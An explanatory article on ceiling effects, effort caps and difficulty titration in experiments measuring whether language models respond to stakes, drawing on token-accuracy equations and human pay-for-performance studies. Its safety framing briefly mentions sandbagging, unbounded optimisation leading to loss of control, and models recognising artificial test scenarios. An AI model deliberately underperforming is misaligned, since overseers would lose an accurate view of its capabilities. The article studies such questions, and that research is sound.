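# Ceiling effects and difficulty titration in experiments on AI stake sensitivity

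## What a stakes experiment measures and why a flat result is ambiguous

A stakes experiment tests whether an AI system works differently when more depends on its work. The experimenter gives the system the same task under two or more conditions, changes only the consequences of success, and looks for a change in the system's effort or the quality of its output. The size of that change is the system's stake sensitivity. Most of the systems in these experiments are large language models, programs that read and write text in units called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one.

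Several stakes experiments have found a flat result, meaning that the quality of the system's work was about the same whether much or little depended on it. This may mean that the system does not act on the stakes. It may also be a ceiling effect, a familiar problem in psychology and educational testing, in which scores or effort are already so close to their maximum that higher stakes cannot raise them. One remedy is difficulty titration, in which the experimenter adjusts the task for each system until its ordinary score falls in a range where extra effort can improve it.

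### The basic experiment

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund some outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the entry won. The prompts came in pairs that were identical except that one offered an outcome the model had ranked high in an earlier round of choices and the other offered one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models then compared the two texts without seeing the promises, and chose the high-stakes text about as often as the low-stakes one.

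An experiment can score answers against a key instead of using judges. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave five models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would let a user donate prize money to a named recipient. One control condition contained only the question. In another, the user needed the prize to support a family, which shows whether high stakes change the score when no particular recipient is involved.

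A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the experimenter repeats each condition many times and compares averages. A result is called flat when the difference between those averages is too small to distinguish from chance. With few repetitions, that can happen even when the stakes have a real effect.

Some experiments record a model's choices instead of its work. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), changing the units of a game's payoffs shifted how often models cooperated, even though the change had no consequence for anyone. So models sometimes react to the numbers in a prompt, and that reaction may not be a response to stakes.

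### Stakes, effort, performance and headroom

The stakes in an experiment are the consequences that depend, or that the experimenter says depend, on how well the system does the task. If a pupil gets the same twenty sums in a practice quiz and an entrance exam, only the stakes differ. In experiments on language models, the stakes are usually described in a sentence in the prompt and aren't real.

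Effort is what the system can choose to put into the task: reasoning tokens, tool calls, checks and repeated attempts. An accountant who adds up a column three times puts in more effort than one who adds it up once. Performance is the quality of the result, in this case whether the total is right.

People can try harder without scoring much better. *High stakes don't make people smarter*, in The Irish Times, describes an experiment that offered 1,236 economics students in Nairobi more than a month's income for good answers on reasoning tests. The students took 40% longer over the questions and did only slightly better, or no better. An experimenter who had recorded only scores might have concluded that the money made little difference to them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured effort separately from performance in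 a simulated world of toy blocks, where a model could take as many imprecise measurements of each block as it liked before building a tower. The number of measurements gauged effort, since a model that is bad at measuring can do its best and still build a poor tower.

Headroom is how far effort or score can rise above its level at low stakes. A pupil who gets 60 out of 100 in the practice quiz has 40 points of headroom for the exam, while one who gets 97 has three. A lack of headroom limits only improvement, so a system near its ceiling can still get worse. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found in *Motivation in Large Language Models* that discouraging messages reliably lowered effort and performance, whereas encouraging ones, including a promised $1,000 reward, brought mixed gains. Limited headroom would produce this pattern, but so would greater sensitivity to discouragement than to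 rewards.

### Why a flat result matters

One concern about advanced AI is that a system might pursue some outcome without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that unlimited optimisation is liable to end in irreversible loss of control, and Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for systems that use unsafe means to reach a distant goal. Stakes experiments are relevant because they seem to show how hard a system will work for an outcome.

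A maximiser keeps adding effort as long as it expects the gain to be worth the extra effort, like a traveller who compares flights until another ten minutes of searching would probably save less money than those ten minutes are worth. A satisficer stops once the result meets a threshold, like a traveller who buys the first flight they find under $300. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in 1955, and Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, define it as a search for an alternative that meets an "aspiration level". Programmers can build the same rule into a learning program. In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), the program explores until it finds an action whose average reward exceeds the aspiration level, and repeats that action from then on.

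A maximiser in this sense stops when the gain from more effort no longer justifies the effort. Higher stakes make each extra check more valuable, so a maximiser has reason to check more if checking can still improve the result. A satisficer may also respond to stakes if its threshold changes with them. For example, the traveller may hold out for a lower fare when buying five tickets.

The reassuring argument from a flat result is that a system that pursued the survival of pandas without limit would work harder on an essay when pandas depended on it, so a system that did not work harder has no such unlimited goal. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the researchers who ran the panda experiment, takes a cautious form of this view. It concludes that some disturbing preferences that language models report, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others, are "likely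 not a safety concern", because promises to satisfy them did not change the models' work. Slama and colleagues make the related point that a system whose preferences do affect its work meets one precondition for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can.

The argument assumes that the system could have tried harder and that trying harder could have raised its score. Without that assumption, even a system willing to do anything to succeed could produce a flat result. Zhou and Ackerman tested for this problem by explicitly telling the models to try as hard as they could, which improved the texts.

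### Seven explanations for one flat line

The system may not value the outcome, so mentioning pandas in the prompt gives it no reason to write better. Zhou and Ackerman interpret their result in roughly this way.

The system may stop once its work is good enough. If the first draft passes the system's threshold, and that threshold doesn't rise with the stakes, the system won't write a second draft at either stakes level.

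A model may show a flat result because it doesn't believe the stakes. It is not very plausible that a sponsor would save pandas because an essay about city traffic was good. Models have also become better at recognising artificial scenarios, according to *Stated Values, Revealed Habits*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. When a reader of the LessWrong post raised this objection, the reply was that promises of harmful outcomes, in the same kind of prompt, did make the texts worse, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is fair evidence against general disbelief, but weaker evidence that models believe any particular promise, since a model might avoid helping with a bioweapon even in a scenario it thought was fictional.

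The system may treat every task as important. Developers train models to give everyone good answers, just as a careful pharmacist counts pills for a cold as exactly as pills for a heart condition. The LessWrong post reports that a very insistent prompt did not raise scores on three standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, and infers that models do their best on those tests by default. A ceiling on the score or on effort could also explain this result.

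The remaining explanations leave room for a system that cares about the stakes a great deal.

A model's score may be unable to rise even if its work improves. This limit is called a score ceiling. A kitchen scale that goes up to five kilograms gives the same reading for a six-kilogram sack and an eight-kilogram one. Judges who cannot tell a good essay from an excellent one create a ceiling well below a perfect score.

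A result may be flat because the system cannot increase its effort. It has then reached an effort ceiling, either because of a cap or because it is already using all the effort it can, like a candidate who writes until the end of a two-hour exam. Users of language models often choose an effort setting in advance. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) explains that Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort when a request omits the setting, so an experimenter who leaves it unset may have left little room for effort to rise above its level in the low-stakes condition. However, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, concluded that the setting acted as an upper budget in two open models, while the number of tokens used depended mostly on the task. Such a budget limits effort only when the system reaches it.

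Finally, the task may be too hard for more effort to improve the result, which is called a floor effect. For example, an extra hour won't help someone solve a crossword in an unfamiliar language. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the similar point that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour.

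Two changes to the experiment can help distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter can make the task harder, so that the low-stakes score drops to perhaps 60% on questions where extra checking still helps. Or the experimenter can penalize effort, for instance by deducting every token from a budget that the system needs for later tasks. The table shows the gap between low and high stakes expected under each explanation. Its last three rows assume that the system responds to stakes when it can.

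| Explanation of the flat result | If the task gets harder | If effort has a price |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not value the outcome | No gap | No gap; any saving is the same at both levels |
| It stops at good enough | No gap with a fixed threshold; a gap if the threshold rises with the stakes | The same |
| It disbelieves the stakes | No gap | No gap, and perhaps no saving if it disbelieves the price as well |
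| It treats every task as important | More effort at both levels, no gap | Little saving at first, and equal saving at both levels |
| Its score cannot rise | A gap opens in the score | A gap may open, as the system skimps at low stakes |
| Its effort cannot rise | The score falls equally at both levels, no gap | A gap opens, as the system saves effort at low stakes |
| The task is too hard for effort to help | No gap; an easier task opens one | No gap in the score |

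Making the task harder exposes a score ceiling but can leave an effort ceiling in place, so experimenters also need to put a price on effort. Neither change shows whether a system doesn't care about the stakes or doesn't believe they are real. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to make the stakes more credible, perhaps by actually paying the money. Several explanations can also hold at once. For example, a system may not care about pandas and may also stop at the first decent essay.

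### Two systems that both score 97%

A hypothetical test has 100 easy questions and three mistakes in its answer key, so a candidate who answers every question correctly scores 97%. A donor gives a charity one cent per correct answer at low stakes and $1,000 at high stakes. System A goes over each question until it is 90% sure of the answer. System B keeps going over it as long as another pass is worth more to the charity than it costs. One pass settles any of these questions, so both systems make one pass and score 97% at both levels of stakes.

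Now the experimenter brings in harder questions and an accurate answer key. One pass gives the right answer 60% of the time, two passes 75%, three 84%, four 90%, five 94%, and six, the maximum allowed, 96%. While passes are free, A stops after four and B uses all six, whatever the stakes. The experimenter then deducts 0.1 cents from the donation for each pass. At low stakes, a third pass would add only 0.09 cents to the expected donation, so B stops after two. At high stakes, even the sixth pass would add $20, so B uses all six.

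| Test | System A, low and high stakes | System B, low and high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 97% and 97% | 97% and 97% |
| Hard questions, free passes | 90% and 90% | 96% and 96% |
| Hard questions, a price on each pass | 90% and 90% | 75% and 96% |

On the easy test, a score ceiling hid the difference between a satisficer and a maximiser. On the hard test with free passes, the limit of six passes again hid B's response, which appeared only when passes had a price. System A remains harder to classify, because its scores would be the same if it thought the donor was fictional and stopped at 90% out of habit.

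## How a ceiling hides a response to stakes

On the easy test in the example above, System B had no reason to make a second pass, because one pass settled every question. With real questions, extra effort usually keeps helping a little, and how quickly the benefit fades determines how much of a response to stakes appears in the score. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, derive an equation for this relationship. In their model, a client pays an agent a share of the value of its answers, and the agent decides which language model to run and how many tokens to spend. The agent can stand for the system in a stakes experiment.

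### Accuracy, tokens and cost

Sreenivas and Larson assume that accuracy climbs steeply with the first tokens and then levels off:

q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here q is the share of questions the system gets right, and x is the number of tokens it spends on each. M is the system's capability ceiling, the accuracy it would approach with unlimited tokens. The rate k determines how quickly q approaches M as x increases. If k is 0.001, every additional 693 tokens halve the gap between q and M.

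Repeated guessing produces the same shape. If a system has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it has not yet solved the problem is 70% after one attempt, 49% after two and 34% after three, so each attempt removes the same proportion of the remaining failures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found this pattern on individual problems when the Pythia family of language models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems (*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, 2025).

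Suppose that each token costs the system c and that a correct answer is worth S to it. In Sreenivas and Larson's contract, S is the agent's share of the reward multiplied by the value of the task. In a stakes experiment, it is whatever the system would gain from being right. The expected net gain on a question is

S·q − c·x

One more token raises accuracy by about M·k·e^(−kx), so a maximiser stops when the value of that gain, S·M·k·e^(−kx), has fallen to the token's cost, c. Solving for x gives the best number of tokens:

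x* = (1/k)·ln(S/S₀), where S₀ = c/(M·k)

S₀ is the level of stakes at which the first token is only just worth using. The maximiser uses no tokens when the stakes S are at or below S₀, and reaches an accuracy of M(1 − S₀/S) when they are above it.

### What a tenfold rise in stakes buys

Tokens grow with the logarithm of the stakes, so each tenfold rise in stakes adds the same number of tokens, about 2.3/k. But the maximiser's accuracy falls short of M by M·S₀/S, so each tenfold rise closes nine tenths of the remaining gap, and further gains in accuracy soon become very small.

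For a system with M = 0.95, k = 0.001 and S₀ = 0.01, the table compares a maximiser with no cap, the same maximiser with a 4,000-token cap, and a satisficer that aims for 90% accuracy. The value of k is realistic for small reasoning models. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to answers on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and got 0.0007 to 0.0008 for two DeepSeek models and 0.0016 to 0.0019 for two Gemma models.

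| Stakes | Maximiser, no cap | Maximiser, 4,000-token cap | Satisficer aiming at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,303 tokens, 85.5% | 2,303 tokens, 85.5% | 2,944 tokens, 90% |
| 1 | 4,605 tokens, 94.1% | 4,000 tokens, 93.3% | 2,944 tokens, 90% |
| 10 | 6,908 tokens, 94.9% | 4,000 tokens, 93.3% | 2,944 tokens, 90% |

Without a cap, the maximiser adds about 2,300 tokens at each step. The first step raises its accuracy by almost nine points and the second by less than one. If the answers are independent, an experimenter needs about 190 at each level of stakes to have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the second rise with the same reliability takes about 11,000 at each level. An experiment that compared stakes of 1 and 10 with a few hundred answers each would probably find no significant rise in accuracy, even though the system had increased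 its effort by half.

At stakes of 0.1, the satisficer scores higher than the maximiser, because the last few points aren't worth the effort to the maximiser. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is a maximiser.

### Score ceilings, effort caps and diminishing returns

Token counts help to show why a maximiser's score has stopped rising, because the system can keep using more tokens after its score reaches the ceiling. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran recent models at several effort settings and picked out the tasks that a model solved at every setting. On such tasks in a software engineering set, raising the setting increased GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task from $0.27 to $1.24 and its average number of model calls from about 15 to 28. The researchers varied effort settings rather than stakes, but an experimenter who raised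 the stakes and counted only solved tasks would also miss an increase of this size.

More effort can stop improving a system's score far below 100%. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, cut off a small DeepSeek model's reasoning after a set number of tokens. On 200 competition problems, its accuracy was about 62.5% whether the limit was 256 tokens or 10,000. Longer reasoning closed none of the remaining gap of more than 37 points, which an experimenter might mistake for headroom. The relevant limit in the equation is therefore M rather than a perfect score.

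An effort cap limits token use directly. The capped maximiser in the table uses the same number of tokens and has the same accuracy at stakes of 1 and 10, because it would use more than 4,000 tokens at either stake without the cap. Its token counts at the cap are censored, meaning that each gives only a lower bound on how many tokens the system would have used.

Some caps are too high to have this effect. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a comparison of prompting methods on multiple-choice questions, models at a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed. Raising the allowance from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.5 to 2.1 points. By contrast, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, report that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut accuracy on basic arithmetic from 72% to 44% for models that normally reason at length. A system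 that reaches a cap may not have been using its effort well. On olympiad-level problems, 43.5% of Oladri and colleagues' runs reached the 10,000-token limit without finishing their reasoning, and only 11.5% of those runs gave the right answer. Models of this type sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, so a higher limit might not have helped some of these runs.

Extra reasoning brings diminishing returns well before any limit is reached. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of two open models' reasoning on olympiad-level problems. For the stronger model, each additional 500 tokens added 3.2 points on average below 2,000 tokens, 0.9 points between 4,000 and 8,000, and 0.1 points between 8,000 and 12,000. A model maximising its score on such a curve can still gain a little by reasoning longer, but noise can easily hide the gain.

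In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, a higher effort setting made GPT-5.6 Terra use 12% more tokens and changed its score by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7). In the example above, 12% more tokens at stakes of 1 would raise accuracy by 0.4 points. Both that gain and zero lie within the interval, so a result like this can't distinguish a small real gain from none.

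### Stakes and difficulty together

Now suppose the questions get harder, so the system needs twice as many tokens to make the same progress. This halves k to 0.0005. If M and the cost of a token stay the same, S₀ doubles to 0.02.

| System and stakes | Original questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, 0.1 | 2,303 tokens, 85.5% | 3,219 tokens, 76.0% |
| Maximiser, 1 | 4,605 tokens, 94.1% | 7,824 tokens, 93.1% |
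| Maximiser, 10 | 6,908 tokens, 94.9% | 12,429 tokens, 94.8% |
| Satisficer aiming at 90%, any stakes | 2,944 tokens, 90% | 5,889 tokens, 90% |

On the harder questions, a tenfold rise in stakes adds about 4,600 tokens to the maximiser's effort, twice as many as before. The difference in its accuracy between stakes of 0.1 and 1 also doubles, to 17 points. The satisficer uses twice as many tokens as before too, but it uses the same number at every level of stakes, so its response to a rise in stakes stays at zero.

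Higher token use on hard questions is therefore not by itself a response to stakes. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, found that token use grew roughly exponentially with question difficulty for essentially every model, with stakes unchanged. An interaction separates the maximiser from the satisficer in the table: raising the stakes adds more tokens on slow questions than on quick ones.

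Making a test harder doesn't enlarge the response to stakes if the added difficulty comes from questions the system can't answer however long it works. Such questions lower M but leave k the same. The maximiser's shortfall from M is c/(k·S), which doesn't depend on M. Halving M in the original example therefore lowers every score, but raising S from 0.1 to 1 still adds 2,303 tokens and about nine points.

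Sreenivas and Larson's fitted values show that this can happen with real benchmarks. For the larger of their two DeepSeek models, the capability ceiling was 92% on MATH but 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions, while k was higher on MMLU-Pro (0.00141, against 0.00073 on MATH). According to the equation, a tenfold rise in stakes would add about 3,150 tokens per question on MATH but only 1,630 on MMLU-Pro. An experimenter who switched from MATH to MMLU-Pro to avoid a ceiling would therefore have made a maximiser's response smaller.

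Other measurements fit better with the idea that harder questions leave more room for effort. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark and at 7,500 on the hardest. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 19 models, accuracy levelled off at moderate amounts of computation on easier mathematics tests and at much larger amounts on olympiad problems and graduate-level science. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models gained no accuracy from higher effort settings on Srivastava and colleagues' basic arithmetic tasks.

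*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) sorted MMLU-Pro questions by how often a model solved them with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and then allowed 15 to 20 times as much computation. Accuracy rose 2.2 points from 94.4% on easy questions, 8.5 points from 53.0% on medium ones, and 9.0 points from 8.4% on hard ones. Sorting by results can exaggerate the gain on hard questions, because a model tends to do better the next time on questions it missed through bad luck. The gain may also disappear when questions are too hard. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of a model's reasoning mattered mainly on questions the model could solve some of the time, and that training a small model to reason more briefly barely changed its accuracy on the hardest ones.

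In all these studies, the researchers controlled the amount of computation or compared answers of different lengths. The results show where extra effort could improve performance, which researchers need to know when designing a stakes experiment, but not whether a system would make that effort when more depended on the answer.

### Where the equation breaks down

A reasoning model may need a long run of tokens before it can give any correct answer. Sreenivas and Larson call these burn-in tokens and estimate that their two DeepSeek models need about 1,000 of them on MATH. Burn-in doesn't change the best number of tokens to produce after it, but the stakes must be high enough to make the burn-in worthwhile. Adding 1,000 burn-in tokens to the original example raises the level of stakes at which the maximiser starts work from 0.01 to about 0.031. At that point, it jumps from no tokens to about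 2,150, and from zero accuracy to 65%. The maximiser would produce no tokens at any two levels of stakes below the threshold, so comparing them would show no response to stakes, even though it responds strongly at other levels.

The rise after burn-in may not be exponential either. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) capped the output of five open models on four reasoning tasks and found S-shaped curves, in which accuracy stayed near zero, rose sharply, and then levelled off. They tested several formulas on data left out of the fit. The Hill curve predicted best overall, with a typical error of 3.6 points, compared with 5.2 for the Weibull, which includes the exponential as a special case. A Hill curve approaches its ceiling more slowly than an exponential does.

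Mixing easy and hard problems has a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues show that failures can fall exponentially on every problem but much more slowly across a benchmark, because a few very hard problems remain unsolved for a long time. If failures across a benchmark are inversely proportional to the tokens spent, a tenfold rise in stakes multiplies a maximiser's tokens by about 3.2 and divides the remaining failures by the same factor. With an exponential, the same rise would add a fixed number of tokens and divide the remaining failures by ten. A real benchmark may therefore leave more room for a visible response than the exponential suggests.

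On some tasks, accuracy eventually falls as reasoning gets longer. Zhou and colleagues forced the stronger model in their experiment to keep reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. Its accuracy reached 55.8% at 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% at 16,000, often because it abandoned a correct answer. They saw a similar decline in runs that became long without this prompting, although those runs may have been long because the problems were hard. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) also found lower accuracy at maximum effort in two cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro on graduate-level science questions and GPT-5.2 on a coding benchmark. If accuracy peaks at 12,000 tokens, a maximiser with this information will stop by then however high the stakes, so its token counts will level off even without a cap.

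The curve also depends on how researchers measure it. Sreenivas and Larson let each model answer every question once, then counted how many correct answers it had finished within x tokens. Their curve therefore describes how long the answers happened to be, and doesn't test whether more thinking about the same question would improve the answer. It shows no correct MATH answers from the larger DeepSeek model in the first 1,000 tokens, whereas Oladri and colleagues found that the same model did about as well as it ever would after 256 tokens of reasoning, possibly because it kept working in its visible answer after they cut off the reasoning. Since estimates for one model can differ this much, an experimenter can't safely borrow k from a published curve.

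A maximiser also needs to know the rough shape of the curve. Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose the right effort level from a description of the task. Sreenivas and Larson told three larger language models the price of tokens, the reward share and the results of the last 20 rounds, and asked them to choose a token budget for a smaller model. All three chose budgets below the optimum, and the budgets stopped growing at higher reward shares. This flat response may come from poor calculation rather than indifference to the reward.

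The equation also requires a penalty for using tokens. If that penalty, c, is zero, a maximiser uses every token it can whenever the stakes are positive, as System B did when passes carried no penalty. Experiments are needed to show whether language models act as if using tokens carries a penalty when none is imposed.

Finally, the satisficer in the tables has a fixed threshold, but real satisficers' thresholds may change. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) recounts that Herbert Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*, paid students to choose the largest of several sums written out in words. Most stopped at the first option above a fixed value, but that value was higher for longer lists or more complicated sums, so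 in this case harder problems went with higher thresholds. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) calculates that the best threshold falls as the cost of searching rises. By the same logic, it should rise when the reward grows and the cost of searching does not.

A satisficer whose threshold rises with the stakes can produce the same interaction between stakes and difficulty as a maximiser. Suppose it aims for 85% accuracy at low stakes and 90% at high stakes. Reaching the higher threshold takes 693 extra tokens on the original questions and 1,386 on the harder ones. If its threshold equalled M(1 − S₀/S) at every level of stakes, its token counts and scores would match the maximiser's exactly. The interaction is therefore evidence that a system responds to stakes, but it doesn't show that the system is a maximiser.

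## What experiments on paid human effort learned about ceilings

Psychologists and economists have varied the reward for a task since at least the 1950s, and they have often found that people did no better when offered more money. This could mean that people were indifferent to the money, were already doing their best, or lacked the skill to do better. Participants usually had good reason to believe they would be paid, because the money was real and sometimes lay on the desk in front of them.

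### Paying students in the United States and Shanghai

Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave a mathematics test to students at two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai. The questions came from PISA, an international comparison of 15-year-olds in which Shanghai ranked first in mathematics in 2012 and the United States 36th. Students had 25 minutes for 25 questions. Just before the test, the experimenters gave about half the students an envelope containing $25, or a similar sum in Chinese money, and said they would take back a dollar for each question answered wrong or left blank. Because the offer was a surprise, any improvement had to come from working harder during the test rather than studying beforehand.

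The money raised the American students' scores but not the Shanghai students'. In an earlier version of the paper, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) put the American gain at 1.36 to 1.59 questions. American students who weren't offered money left many questions blank in the second half of the test. The offer raised the share of second-half questions attempted by about 10 percentage points. Students offered money also got a larger share of the questions they attempted right, so they weren't simply guessing more. The researchers argue that the Americans had been holding back, while the Shanghai students were already "at or near their output frontier".

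A score ceiling is another possible explanation. In the study's public registration, Gneezy (2018) reports that students without the offer averaged 20.5 out of 25 in Shanghai and 10.2 in the United States. But according to the 2017 version, the largest gain in the first Shanghai sessions came at the highest-scoring school, where a ceiling should have allowed the smallest. The American results also count against a ceiling, because every group improved, including one that averaged 19.3 without the money, close to the Shanghai average.

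Limited headroom can still make a response hard to detect. The American gain closed about a tenth of the gap between the average score and a perfect one. Closing the same share of the gap in Shanghai would raise the average score by less than half a question. According to the registration, the Shanghai sample was large enough to reliably detect only a rise of about one question, even after the experimenters repeated the test in 2018 and brought the total from 280 students to 656. The final estimates, near zero for boys and slightly negative for girls, give no sign of a small gain, but they don't rule one out.

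No one directly measured how hard the Shanghai students worked. They answered the last questions about as often without the money as with it, but a count of answers doesn't show how carefully students checked them. They may have been working as hard as they could, or only as hard as they thought the test deserved. The American Economic Association's *Putting forth their best effort?* (2019), a summary of the study, describes them as more motivated to do well whatever the stakes, which fits either possibility.

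The weakest American students showed a floor effect. The money led them to attempt more questions, but their scores barely rose, possibly because they didn't understand the material. The same $25 thus raised both effort and scores for some students but only effort for others. Setting one difficulty level for everyone will probably produce a similar mixture in other experiments, and averaging over the whole group will hide it.

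### Longer thinking, similar answers

In the Nairobi experiment described earlier, in which students took longer but hardly improved, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong in predictable ways (*Cognitive Biases*). In one, students had to find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball together cost 110 shillings and the bat cost 100 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5, though 10 is tempting. Other questions asked how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, or which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds.

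Each student first answered two questions for no bonus. The experimenters then offered a bonus of either 130 shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130) for a correct answer to one of two further questions, chosen at random. The table compares the two bonuses.

| Question | Average time, $1.30 and $130 | Correct answers, $1.30 and $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions such as the bat and ball | 157 and 213 seconds | 38% and 48% |
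| Probability, stated abstractly | 303 and 445 seconds | 11% and 8% |
| Probability, with counts and a diagram | 369 and 560 seconds | 25% and 33% |
| Card rule, stated abstractly | 175 and 227 seconds | 19% and 14% |
| Card rule, in a familiar setting | 106 and 135 seconds | 59% and 62% |

The larger bonus made students take longer on every kind of question, but only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. Scores had plenty of room to rise, and the students had enough time, since none of them used the full 100 minutes allowed for the session.

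Enke and colleagues conclude that solving most of these problems depends on finding the right way to look at them, which extra effort doesn't easily provide. Pausing over the bat and ball question can be enough to see that 10 must be wrong, because the bat alone would then cost 110. But someone who misunderstands how to combine probabilities can spend nine minutes on the mammogram question and still have no reason to doubt the answer. Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Students also rated their confidence in their answers to the trick questions at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, so some may have thought they had nothing left to improve.

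The size of the bonus mattered too. Students spent about as long on a question for $1.30 as for nothing. An experimenter who had compared only those two conditions would have found no change in effort, and might have concluded that the students didn't care about money or were already working flat out. The $130 bonus showed that neither was true. (The questions without a bonus always came first, which makes that comparison less reliable than the one between the two bonuses.)

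Experts were poor at predicting which tasks people would do better on when offered a bonus. Enke and colleagues showed the unpaid results to 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students who had studied experimental economics. On average, these forecasters expected performance to rise by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. An experimenter who assumes, without testing, that more effort will improve performance on a task may be making the same mistake.

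### When pay helps and when skill is the limit

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied participants' pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. They explain this using the economic idea of production, in which performance depends on both labour (mental effort) and capital (the skills and knowledge a person brings to the task). Higher pay can increase effort during an hour in the laboratory, but it can rarely increase skills or knowledge in that time.

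On this account, pay makes little difference to performance when a task is so easy that nearly everyone does well with little effort, or so hard that almost nobody has the necessary skill. (Camerer and Hogarth mostly call the first case a floor and the second a ceiling, the reverse of how the terms are used in educational testing.) Pay helps most when people have the skill but need to concentrate, as in memorising lists, keeping track of past results or copying data.

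The effect of pay can change with a small change in the task. In one study, participants read a list of 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company. Those who could earn money for each item they remembered worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee. They recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group, but when participants only had to pick the items out of a longer list, the scores were 16.3 and 15.8. Extra effort apparently helps recall more than recognition.

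Two studies by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in the late 1960s measured effort by pupil width, since pupils widen when people think hard. In the first, participants heard four digits and repeated them after adding 0 or 1 to each. Higher pay widened their pupils but didn't make them more accurate. In the second, participants learned pairs such as "3-frogs" and had to name the noun when they heard the digit. Higher pay again widened their pupils, and they recalled 55% of the nouns that earned them more, compared with 18% of the others.

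Camerer and Hogarth attribute the flat accuracy in the digit study to a score ceiling, because participants got 88% right even at low pay. That may be only part of the explanation. Scores could still have risen by 12 points, and accuracy was lower at high pay, at 82%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who have heard a string of four digits once may be unable to improve their answers by trying harder. Whatever kept the scores flat, pupil measurements did show a response to pay.

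Higher pay can also make performance worse. In a 1962 experiment by Sam Glucksberg, some participants solved a puzzle with a helpful visual clue and others without it. A prize for speed cut the average solution time from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes with the clue, but raised it from 7.4 to 11.1 minutes without it. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people who try harder on such puzzles can become fixed on an obvious approach that doesn't work. Researchers who make a task harder in order to avoid a ceiling run this risk. If a test mixes the two kinds of problem, gains on one can cancel losses on the other, leaving the average flat even though participants are responding strongly to the incentive.

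Higher pay often reduced the spread of answers without changing their mean, probably because fewer participants answered carelessly. An experimenter who compares only the means of two conditions would miss this effect.

Camerer and Hogarth also noticed that introducing a payment changed behaviour more often than raising a modest one, and they saw little reason to expect much from very large stakes. The Nairobi results support them on performance but not on effort, which responded only to the very large bonus. Camerer and Hogarth's review is limited as evidence about ceilings because they counted studies they happened to know of and those in four economics journals, and did not calculate how large an effect each study could have detected. They acknowledge that some results listed as "no effect" may be small effects that the studies were too small to find.

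### Tasks that people do at full speed anyway

Economists designed simple chores, known as real-effort tasks, to reduce the role of skill. Researchers have since given these tasks to language models too. One of the most popular shows 48 sliders on a screen. Participants have two minutes to drag as many as they can to the midpoint, and they usually repeat this ten times. Anyone can do it, so the number of sliders they position correctly should reflect how hard they are trying.

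In 2015, experimenters at the University of Pittsburgh paid different groups of students half a cent, two cents or eight cents per slider. The students completed an average of 26.1, 26.6 and 27.3 sliders per round, respectively. Raising the pay sixteenfold increased output by less than 5%, while practice alone added about four sliders between the first round and the last. The experimenters calculated that they would need about 90 people at each of the lowest and highest pay levels to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

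Nobody completed all 48 sliders, so the score had not reached its formal maximum, but the students may have been working at nearly full speed even for half a cent. When the ten experimenters tried the task themselves without pay, they all did their best to beat their previous scores, and there was nothing else to do. Three quarters of the students said that no lower rate would have made them slow down. The experimenters couldn't rule out a different explanation, that extra effort doesn't produce more sliders.

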